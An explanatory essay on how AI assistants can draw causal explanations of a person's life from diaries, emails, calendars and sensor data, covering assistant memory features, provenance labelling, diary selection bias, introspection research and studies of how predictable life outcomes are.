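# How AI models should explain a person's life from their diaries, emails and records

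## What it means to explain a life from its records

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can read a person's diaries, emails, calendars and health data and answer questions about them. Many questions are about facts, such as the date of a flight. Others call for an explanation, such as why a job ended or why a whole year went badly. The outcome is the event or condition in the person's life that needs explaining. The archive is the diaries, emails, messages, calendars, photographs and sensor records that the person gives the model to read. Therapists and biographers have long done similar work by hand, usually with far less text and more time to ask questions.

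The request is often short. A user might connect an email account, upload ten years of diary entries and ask, "Why do my relationships end?" *Using AI to analyze life patterns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a real project that moved from summary to causal explanation. The author gave a model worksheets from yearly self-reviews, found its summaries hard to follow, and asked for simpler language and tables that copied the answers word for word. Later, the author added a timeline of significant events and asked the model to analyse how they related to the answers, and also wanted a diagram for each year showing how that year's problems contributed to each other.

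It is hard to say how often people ask such questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations with Claude sought personal guidance. Relationships made up 12% of those, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent*. Guidance here means advice on what to do next, so the 6% doesn't measure how often people ask about the past. But advice on whether to leave a partner usually draws on some view of why the earlier partnerships failed.

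### Four kinds of answer

If someone asks a model "Why do my relationships end?", it can respond with a summary, a pattern, a prediction or a causal claim, but only a causal claim answers the question.

A summary restates the archive in fewer words, for example that the user has had four relationships since 2014 and the longest lasted three years. Anyone with the same papers can check it line by line. A pattern is a regularity across the entries, for example that three of the four relationships ended within six months of a job change. Checking it means also counting the job changes after which no relationship ended. A prediction is about something not yet in the archive, such as the chance that the present relationship will end if the user changes jobs next spring, and it can be checked only by waiting to see what happens.

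A causal claim means that the outcome would have been different, or less likely, if something earlier had been different. One example is the claim that a user's last relationship would have survived the year if the user had stayed in their old job. No diary entry can confirm this directly, because the user left the job.

A pattern in a person's records can predict events without explaining them. Suppose a user grows restless every few years, and the restlessness leads both to a new job and to a break-up. Job changes would then predict break-ups, but turning down the next offer would not save a relationship. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) defines a causal model as one that distinguishes interventions from observations. In the notation it takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, p(y|x) is the probability of y when x is observed, and p(y|do(x)) is the probability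 of y when someone makes x happen. The user's archive contains evidence about p(y|x), but a user who wants the next relationship to last needs to know p(y|do(x)).

Ordinary prose often doesn't keep the four answers separate. "After you moved to Leeds, the two of you grew apart" can pass for a summary of dates, but most readers will infer that the move caused the distance. Implying more than the evidence can justify is epistemic overreach, even if nothing in the explanation is plainly false. Readers can also make the unsupported inference themselves. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes receiving ChatGPT's review of a year and 909 conversations, which included three recurring themes. The themes were accurate, but Blashki was later troubled by having immediately accepted them as a considered verdict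 when they were a pattern drawn from many exchanges.

### What a causal claim asserts

Maya, a fictional example, left her doctorate in March of her third year. She had been writing in her diary about wanting to leave since the previous June. Her father fell ill in September, and in November her supervisor announced plans to leave. Her email is complete and contains no messages from recruiters before she resigned. She also has a calendar and a sleep tracker.

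The claim that her father's illness caused Maya to leave has two parts. The first is that he fell ill and she left, which the archive can show. The second is that if he had stayed well, with everything up to September unchanged, Maya would have stayed, or at least would have been less likely to go. Philosophers call this second part a counterfactual. It is what makes the claim causal, so a model that cannot state it has not yet made a causal claim.

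Some supposed causes fail at this point because it is hard to say what their absence would have meant. If Maya left because she lacked determination, we have to ask what a more determined Maya would have been like, and whether she would have chosen the same doctorate. The illness is easier to reason about, because it is fairly clear what would have been different without it.

To explain an outcome, we also need an alternative to compare it with, called its contrast. "Why did Maya leave?" is at least two questions. One is why she left instead of finishing her doctorate. She had already recorded her wish to leave in June, so her father's illness in September cannot have started it, and we have to look earlier, to the first two years of the doctorate. The other is why she left in March and not the summer before, when she already wanted to go. The first two years explain this poorly because they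 came before both dates. The illness and the supervisor's announcement are better candidates because they happened in between. Two people can argue at length about whether the supervisor "really" mattered when one is explaining why she wanted to leave and the other is explaining when she left.

A contrast also helps with a familiar weakness of the counterfactual test. Suppose the illness or the supervisor's departure alone would have made Maya resign by the summer. Without one of them, she would still have resigned because of the other, so a strict reading of the test gives the absurd result that neither caused her to leave. Asking why she left in March and not in July may separate the two causes, if one of them brought the date forward. If it doesn't, the model should name both.

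The last distinction is between causes in general and the cause of one event. "Sleep loss lowers mood" is a general claim. Researchers can test it by keeping some volunteers awake and letting others sleep, and it can be true even if many tired people feel fine. "Maya's mood was low this week because she slept badly" is a claim about a single event. The general claim makes bad sleep a plausible cause of her low mood that week, but doesn't show that it was the cause. Maya may have had bad news from the hospital the same week, which could have spoiled both her sleep and her mood. Even if her own data showed low mood after most short nights, that wouldn't establish what caused it this week. The relevant measure for a single event is the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred.

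A user who asks why "my relationships" end is asking for a general claim about one person, based on perhaps four events. A model can reasonably ask whether the user wants to understand all the break-ups or just the last one, because the explanations may differ.

Everyday events are sometimes easier to explain than this suggests. Lange and Kording observe that most things that happen to people have one or a few causes, if we describe them in terms of agents and their actions. We can explain a broken vase by saying that the cat knocked it off the shelf, without describing the physics of brittle failure. A resignation nine months after the first recorded wish to leave is harder to explain because the possible causes overlap in time and nobody saw which of them led to it.

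### What assistants can read and remember

By late 2026, a person in Maya's position could have given a commercial assistant access to most of her archive without writing code. In these products, memory is information the assistant carries from one conversation to the next. OpenAI launched it for ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved items. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can now also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that users on every plan became able to connect iCloud mail and calendars in October. That month, the iPhone app also began offering page-by-page scanning of paper notes, and paying users could upload audio recordings.

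OpenAI's separate guide, *Health in ChatGPT*, explains that users in the United States can connect medical records and Apple Health, which also collects data from wearables such as Oura and Garmin. They can then ask how changes in sleep and activity relate to their routine. The synced data does not create memories, but a conversation about it can.

Google says users can also connect its assistant, Gemini, to sources including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps. In November, Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* that users could also connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans and saves topics without the user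 asking. It leaves out health, religious belief, politics and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in. An explanation based only on that memory could therefore miss an illness that the user had discussed at length.

A model with access to an archive may read only part of it. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of the Gemini feature, Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore picks out the pieces that seem relevant to the question and passes only those to the model. This works well for many purposes, but the selection matters in a case like Maya's, where the lack of messages from recruiters is evidence. A model can report that lack only if something has searched the whole mailbox.

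Sensor data usually goes through a further step, conversion into text, before it reaches the model, and information can be lost on the way. For example, the model might receive a night of data from Maya's tracker as the words "slept poorly". *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track and reflect on their moods, and found that the tools relied heavily on converting physiological and behavioural signals in this way.

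Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in OpenAI's internal tests. Such tests measure whether the model recalls a fact when it is needed, not whether that fact explains anything.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a memory contains. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users, who used European data protection law to obtain their chat histories and then donated them. The researchers analysed the histories of 80 people and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of those people.

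ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries unprompted, so the users had mostly not chosen what it kept about them. Only 84 entries followed an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed any with unusual wording, but the imbalance is far too large for missed requests to explain.

Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label each entry for emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs and other mental states, and its labels matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time on a smaller sample. Desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14%. Some entries were deeply personal, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

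The most relevant finding for explanation is that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures word overlap, or how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's text. The overlap is 84% when entries are compared with the user's full history, which includes earlier memory entries, but 47% when they are compared only with the message that triggered them. Dash and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the full history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak entries, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana when the user had only asked for bands like Nirvana.

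These entries appear to belong to what OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories, a list of separate items. The newer system keeps a running summary, and the percentages may not apply to it. Still, the finding for the system studied is fairly reassuring, because most of what ChatGPT stored was close to what people had typed.

### Why a faithful record does not settle the cause

A model can be faithful to a person's records and still be wrong about their life. Venkatachary lists errors that Gemini can make with genuine documents. It may infer from an emailed receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner who has since left. In each example, the model is wrong about what happened, even before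 it tries to explain why.

People can also be wrong about causes, even when their beliefs are recorded accurately. Another entry in the ChatGPT study records that a user finds marijuana helpful for slowing down and not rushing through tasks. That may be exactly what the user thinks, but the user may only have noticed that marijuana and unhurried evenings go together. Dash and colleagues checked entries against users' words, as they set out to do, but such a check can't show whether a user's belief about a cause is right.

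Lange and Kording explain why a larger archive would not close the gap by itself. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, probably because aptitude shortens the work and raises the grade. Data on a thousand more students would only make the correlation more certain. Aptitude here is a confounder, a hidden common cause, and removing its influence takes either outside knowledge of which causal stories are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention. A diary five times as long has the same problem, because it contains five times as many coincidences of this sort. One term in which Maya's supervisor happened to be away might be more useful than another year of entries, because it would show how she fared when that one thing changed.

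Suppose that, a year after resigning, Maya tells an assistant she left because her father was ill, and the assistant stores the sentence. On the scale Dash and colleagues used, this entry gets the highest rating, "directly stated". The assistant can then use it as background in later conversations, and the researchers note that earlier memories may influence how new ones form. By the time Maya asks why she gave up the doctorate, the assistant may have several entries that agree, all derived from that one remark. Her diary from June, three months before her father fell ill, is still in the archive, and any explanation of why she left has to account for it.

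## Reading the archive: what it records and what it leaves out

Before a model looks for causes, it should turn the archive into a dated timeline and label the evidence for each item. Four labels cover most cases. An item is *observed* if something captured it as it happened, such as a sent email or a tracker's reading. It is *reported at the time* if someone described it within a day or so, and *reported later* if they described it after that. It is *inferred* if a model or a person worked it out from other items. Part of the timeline for Maya, the fictional doctoral student, might look like this:

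| When it happened | When and where recorded | Item | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Same day, diary | Maya wants to leave the doctorate | Reported at the time |
| September | Same day, diary | Her father falls ill | Reported at the time |
| November | Same day, email | Her supervisor announces plans to leave | Observed |
| January | Nightly, sleep tracker | Most nights show under six hours of sleep | Observed |
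| January | Later, assistant's summary | Worry about her father keeps her awake | Inferred |
| March | Same day, email | She resigns | Observed |
| March | A year later, chat with an assistant | She left because her father was ill | Reported later |

A label applies to one statement, not a whole document. The supervisor's email is direct evidence of the announcement, but if the supervisor also gives a reason for the move, that reason is only the supervisor's report.

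*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a finer scheme for classifying records in personal archives, with separate types for observations, quotations, feelings, interpretations, declared preferences and model-generated text. Each record also includes the speaker, the time of the event, the time of recording and links to any earlier records it is based on. Keeping both times stops a model from counting a recollection written in the evening as a new event. In one of the paper's examples, a diarist answers a question about the previous Sunday with a photograph from a later hackathon, and a careless summary could wrongly date the hackathon to that Sunday.

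The links also show when several entries, such as summaries repeating Maya's remark about her father, come from a single source. Even separate sources can share a bias, as when a diary entry and an email to a friend both reflect the mood of the same bad evening.

Labels alone don't protect a model from misleading summaries. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small public model 32 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no question that the original record settled, and asked each question twice with the options in a different order. With labelled records, the model got 45 of 64 answers right. Adding one summary that contradicted the record lowered the score to 34, and five copies lowered it to 32, which is no better than guessing. When software removed the summaries first, the score was necessarily 45 again, because the model saw the same text as before. A frontier model would probably do better, but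 leaving earlier AI summaries out of the first reading is easy.

There is better evidence that separating sources from conclusions helps. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores exact passages apart from the claims drawn from them and requires every claim to point to a passage. On 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, it averaged 48 out of 100, and the next best system averaged 41. On resolving contradictions, it scored 32 and the same competitor scored 21. It scored only 29 on putting events in order.

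Many memory systems also discard information that explanations need. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the widely used system Mem0 overwrites or deletes old facts and loses their sources when it updates them. *CALM* (2026) instructs its model to answer with the newest supported version when memories conflict. This rule works for Maya's address but not for her reasons, because an explanation of a decision she made in March depends on what she thought by then, even if she thinks something else now.

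### Errors models make when reading

Models can have the right dates and still get the order wrong. *SAGE* (2026) examined 22 errors on questions about time and found that in 10 of them the software had retrieved all the relevant evidence. In one of these, the evidence showed that a router was set up on 15 January and a thermostat on 10 February, but the model answered that the thermostat came first. Ordinary code can sort dates and count days, so a model doesn't need to do either itself.

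Real archives are harder than chat logs. *According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,038 questions about roughly four years of real emails, photographs and videos. Some are about total hotel spending when the booking emails and final invoices disagree. When given exactly the right items, GPT-5 scored 85% overall and 75% on a hard set that needed about six items per question. When systems had to find the evidence themselves and a much smaller model answered, none reached 20% on the hard set. Newer models may do better. The format of the records also mattered. Given the right evidence, the small model scored 47% on the hard set when each item had separate fields for details such as time and place, and 26% when the same information was in prose. A timeline is therefore useful to the model as well as to the person checking it.

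Models can misread a diarist's reasons for keeping a diary. Goloviznina, Sergeev and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Why We Write Diaries?*, had models search 38,332 Soviet diary entries from the 1920s for the writers' stated reasons for keeping a diary. Human annotators agreed with 77% of GPT-4o's selections and 48% of DeepSeek-V3's. Some errors came from mistaking whose diary the writer meant. For example, one extracted purpose, getting to know Korolenko's experience, came from an entry that mentioned someone else's diary. In other cases, the models mistook remarks about a different kind of writing, or a resolution to keep the diary neatly, for the diary's purpose.

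The researchers had removed the writers' identities, which may have made the first error more likely. A model reading Maya's archive would know her name, but the archive would also contain forwarded emails, copied poems and shared documents, and the model should work out whose words they are before using them. The models in the diary study date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. However, the task was only to find purposes that people had written down, which is easier than finding causes that nobody wrote down.

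Writing style is a poor guide to when a text was written or who wrote it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents that frontier models made severe errors when judging a writer's age from text, although it used only three texts and had no human raters for comparison. A model that finds an undated notebook should ask when Maya wrote it.

### The days people write about

Diaries overrepresent the kinds of days on which people are more likely to write. Suppose 30 of every 100 days are bad for Maya, and she writes on 80% of bad days and 20% of good ones. Over 100 days, she will write 24 entries about bad days and 14 about good ones. Bad days then make up about 63% of her entries, so a model that treats the diary as a fair sample will estimate about twice as many bad days as she had.

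The diarist writes on 80% of bad days and 20% of good days. If the model has these rates, it can correct for the difference by dividing the number of each kind of entry by its rate. Her 24 bad-day entries then represent 30 bad days, and her 14 good-day entries represent 70 good days.

The diary alone does not contain those rates. It shows 24 bad days, 14 good days and 62 days with no entry, so anywhere from 24% to 86% of her days could have been bad. Maya's estimate of how often she writes on bad days would narrow that range a lot. Her 24 entries imply 30 bad days in all if she thinks she writes on about 80% of them, and 60 if she thinks it is nearer 40%. Daily mood scores from an app would be better still, provided she didn't skip them on particular kinds of day. Without such evidence, the model should give the full range or say that it cannot tell how common bad days were.

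Selective writing can also make unrelated events look related. Imagine that bad nights and trouble in the lab each affect half of Maya's days, independently of each other, and that she writes whenever at least one of them happens. Over 100 days, she writes 75 entries. Of the 50 that follow a bad night, half mention trouble in the lab. The other 25 all mention it, because she wouldn't have written otherwise. From the diary alone, a bad night would seem to halve the risk of trouble in the lab. Reweighting the entries cannot fix this, since she wrote none on the days when neither happened. The model would have to learn about those days elsewhere, perhaps from her sleep tracker and the lab's calendar.

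Writing habits also change. If Maya wrote nothing all summer, she might have been happy, or too low to write, so a rise in gloomy entries may only reflect a change in when she writes. People's reasons for writing also affect what they record. In the Soviet diaries, Goloviznina and colleagues found that writers under 17 leaned towards self-analysis, while those over 60 gave only purposes connected with preserving memories, though the comparison rests on 109 stated purposes. Newer software still has this problem, because most of the mood-tracking tools that Liu and colleagues reviewed depend on the user to type or chat, and people may not make that effort every day.

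### Emails, sensors and missing records

People write emails for particular readers. Researchers who study self-presentation assume that people often try to give others a particular impression of themselves (summarised in Kenny and DePaulo, 1993). Maya might tell her supervisor that she is excited about the next experiment and tell a friend the same evening that she dreads it. The timeline should record the recipient of each message, and the model shouldn't combine the two messages to conclude that she was mildly enthusiastic. Diaries can have intended readers too, and Goloviznina and colleagues warn that a diarist may want to distort events.

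Sensor data isn't shaped by a wish to impress a reader, but it is narrower than what people want to know. Maya's tracker estimates sleep from signals such as movement and heart rate, but doesn't measure whether she felt rested or what kept her awake. Even an accurate reading needs context. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* gives the example of a body temperature of 39°C, which means different things for a teething toddler, a man about to miss a friend's wedding, and a low-paid worker who cannot afford to stay at home.

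An archive also leaves out whatever left no trace, such as phone calls, conversations in corridors, and messages deleted after a quarrel. These gaps are rarely random. Men wrote 84% of the Soviet diary entries, and experts cited by Goloviznina and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to women destroying their diaries and partly to women having less time to keep them. A model that treated that archive as representative of Soviet life would overlook many women for reasons closely tied to how they lived.

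A missing record is evidence that something didn't happen only to the extent that the archive would have recorded it. Maya's email has no messages from recruiters before she resigned. If nine in ten approaches from recruiters would have left an email, the lack of one cuts the odds that she was approached to a tenth of what they were. If recruiters in her field usually telephone or use another site, and only half of approaches would appear in her email, the lack of one halves the odds.

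Models tend to fill such gaps when someone asks them for a story. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked a book of 366 daily reflections that ChatGPT models had written in the first person about Renze's life, mostly from a template and a daily quotation. An AI auditor compared the main scene in each reflection with memoirs, talks and other records, and could confirm only 12. Many of the rest put real employers and places into invented scenes. In a later test, GPT-5.4 wrote entries for 60 of the days, using excerpts from the records and told to include only supported material. AI raters still couldn't confirm the scene in 50 of them. Inspirational memoir invites invention more than a question about causes does, so the rate may be lower when a model is asked to explain why something happened.

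Renze also distinguishes what a record contradicts from what it doesn't contain, a distinction that applies to any archive. The records contradicted only 19 of the 366 entries, and some of the other unconfirmed scenes may have happened without anyone writing them down. If Maya mentions a conversation that doesn't appear in her archive, the model should mark it as reported later and unconfirmed rather than treat it as false.

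### The diarist's own explanations

Maya's diary will contain explanations as well as events. If she wrote in June, "I want to leave because nobody here cares about my work", that is good evidence of what she believed in June. The belief may have helped cause her resignation, even if her colleagues did care. But she may have been wrong about why she wanted to leave, and psychologists have long doubted that people can identify their reasons just by looking inward.

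Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case for doubting people's explanations of their own behaviour in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they gave reasons such as their mother using Tide.

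Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. On this view, people are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them knows why. People are likely to be wrong when the real cause is inconspicuous or seems too small, or when several plausible causes compete. In one study, insomniacs blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours. Maya had several plausible causes to choose from: an illness, a departing supervisor and an old wish to leave.

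They did not claim that people know nothing special about themselves. People know their own history, feelings, plans and what they were paying attention to, usually better than any observer. A model should therefore give more weight to "I felt sick before every lab meeting" than to "the lab meetings are why I'm leaving".

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The hidden influence may not have been the main one, so some of the reasons people gave could have been correct. Some people may also have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, arguing that their review of earlier research was selective and that their results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. Other critics reanalysed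 a related experiment and found evidence that people had some access to their reasons. Researchers who ask people to think aloud defended reports made during a task, but later tests of that method found that people forgot or invented a substantial amount when they reported afterwards.

Choice blindness experiments, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced in 2005, gave stronger reason to doubt people's explanations of their own choices. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

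One reply is that such participants had forgotten which face they chose, and that inventing reasons after a trick doesn't show that people invent them when nobody has deceived them. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues gave another reply in 2013, reporting that people noticed the swap far more often after an interviewer had helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. This suggests that how well people can access their reasons depends partly on how and when someone asks.

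Maya's decision took nine months and filled pages of her diary, so it was very different from the choices in the stocking and photograph experiments. Those experiments show that sincerity and confidence are weak grounds for thinking an explanation right, though they don't show that hers is wrong. A model should therefore list her explanation as one candidate among several and look for other evidence.

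### When memory and the record disagree

Delay makes explanations less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson expected them to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the less obvious influences and fill the gaps with the usual causes. Anyone would accept "I left because my father was ill" as a reason. That doesn't count against it, but it is also the kind of reason a person would still give after forgetting the details.

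People also misremember their earlier opinions. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants wrote essays against their own views and were made to feel they had chosen to do so. Their views shifted towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while a comparison group recalled their earlier opinions accurately. Maya gave her account after a year rather than a week, so it may reflect her current view of the doctorate as much as her view at the time.

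Memories of events can change too. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students write down how they learned of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion the morning after it happened, then asked them again more than two years later. Many gave confident accounts that contradicted their earlier ones. Talking with an AI chatbot can also implant false memories, according to laboratory work that Renze cites.

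Entries that look ahead need similar care. In *Forecasting feelings*, a study by Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues, 30 people predicted their moods at the start of each day and week for two weeks. Their predictions explained less than 10% of the variation in their daily moods. If Maya wrote in February that March would be unbearable, the entry shows that she felt dread in February, but it shows very little about what March was like.

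When an old entry and a later account disagree, the model should keep both on the timeline. The entry is usually the better guide to what Maya felt and believed at the time, but her later account may add something she left out of the diary, such as a phone call. The model can enter the call with the date she gives for it and the date she mentioned it.

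## How far one person's outcome can be explained at all

Before a model joins the events in the timeline into a story, it should decide how much confidence any story about this outcome could deserve. It can judge this from research on how well detailed records predict people's lives, and from base rates, which are how often the outcome happens to similar people with and without the supposed cause.

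### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, in which researchers interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. Participants in the Challenge received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

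In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, a layoff of the child's main caregiver, and that caregiver's participation in job training. The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R², where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

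The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model used four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others.

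The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were large for families who had experienced the event and small for those who had not. This matters for explaining a person's life because people mostly ask about things that did happen to them.

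### Why the outcomes were hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They deliberately chose many families whose child's grades at 15 were far above or below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer for each family knew neither the grades nor the prediction.

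They divided the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the study recorded about the child by age nine, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which is how much grades vary among children with identical records. No method using the same records can remove it. The second term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for children with those records. It arises because there are too few cases, or there is too little expert knowledge, to work out that average.

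Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. Bella had a settled childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. In the one term the study asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a four-point scale, compared with a predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

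Other facts could have been collected by age nine, but the survey missed them or recorded them crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning during a chaotic period at home, and Lola later averaged 3.75, when the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not show that the two fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, who averaged 1.25.

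A diary could have contained all of these details, and having them would help with irreducible error. But Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding details can make learning error worse, because each person becomes harder to compare with anyone else. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Maya, the fictional doctoral student, has an archive far more detailed than any survey, but almost nobody else has a matching one from which a model could learn what usually happens next.

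### What newer models can predict

Prediction methods have improved a lot since 2017, but predictions of individual lives have improved less. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, studied the same families again and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. They used only established methods, so their results don't show how well a large language model would do.

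*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey, and a smaller group used government records covering the whole population. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model either misses births or predicts births that don't happen. With government records, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57 and the winner, an older method based on decision trees, scored 0.59. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved scores only slightly.

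The best survey model scored 0.76. It found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. But a model that used only people's stated intentions about having children scored 0.64, and most of the submitted models did no better. An archive often contains such intentions, which is an advantage over official records. Maya wrote in her diary in June that she wanted to leave. That entry may be a better guide to whether she would leave than her age, department and funding combined, though it doesn't explain why she wanted to.

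Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated couples whose chances of conceiving, miscarrying or having contraception fail matched medical research. Even a model given all other relevant information about this simulated world could score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. Better data and methods could therefore improve on 0.76 but could not make the predictions perfect.

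In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of 65,606 people in a German survey as sequences of dated events, such as starting a job, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They then trained an existing language model with 24 billion parameters on most of these histories and tested it on the rest. The table compares the model with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method.

| What the model had to predict | LifeSentence | XGBoost |
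|---|---|---|
| The type of the next event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| The type of the next event and the person's age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Death, when it was the next event | 29.8% | 10.3% |

LifeSentence is much better at predicting when events will happen, but only slightly better at predicting what will happen. Some events are also easy to predict, such as the end of military service once it has begun. The scores can't be compared with those from the Fragile Families Challenge, because predicting the next event in a life is a different task from predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead.

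LifeSentence also reproduces known social patterns, such as the fall in women's income after childbirth. It learned these from events that tend to occur together, and its developers say that some may come from stereotypes in the text used to train the original model. In another test, they gave it a person's history up to about age 25 and one event from around age 65, and it filled in the four decades between. The result overlapped fairly well with the person's real life, but a plausible account of those decades isn't evidence of what caused the later event.

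LifeSentence's developers suggest using it to explore what-if questions. A user could delete a divorce from someone's history and see how the predicted future changes. The new prediction would reflect what tends to happen to people with no divorce in their records. Those people may differ from this person in many other ways, so the prediction would not show what would have happened to this person without the divorce. LifeSentence also produces a single future with no reliable measure of uncertainty, which its developers say they must fix before anyone applies it to individuals.

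### Explaining an outcome that nobody could predict

An outcome that was hard to predict may still be explainable, because explanation starts from different information. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates this with Juanita, a woman who takes the drug Lipitor. A forecaster asks whether she will develop diabetes. Once she has developed it, the question is whether the drug was the cause, and by then we may also know much more about what happened in between. Nobody could have predicted Bella's grades from her childhood, but once we know that her father died, his death is an obvious candidate for the cause.

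A cause can also be necessary for an outcome without making it likely. Suppose 1 in 100 doctoral students leave in an ordinary term, and 10 in 100 leave after a fire in their lab. Even after a fire, the best prediction for any student is that they will stay. But if fires strike labs at random, only about one of the ten who leave would have left anyway, so at least nine left because of the fire.

Conversely, a model can predict an outcome very well and still provide almost no information about its cause. Suppose 95% of students who attend a writing workshop submit their thesis, and so do 94% of similar students who don't attend. Predicting that an attendee will submit is nearly always right. But only 6 in 100 students fail to submit without the workshop, so it can have made the difference for at most 6 of every 95 attendees who submitted.

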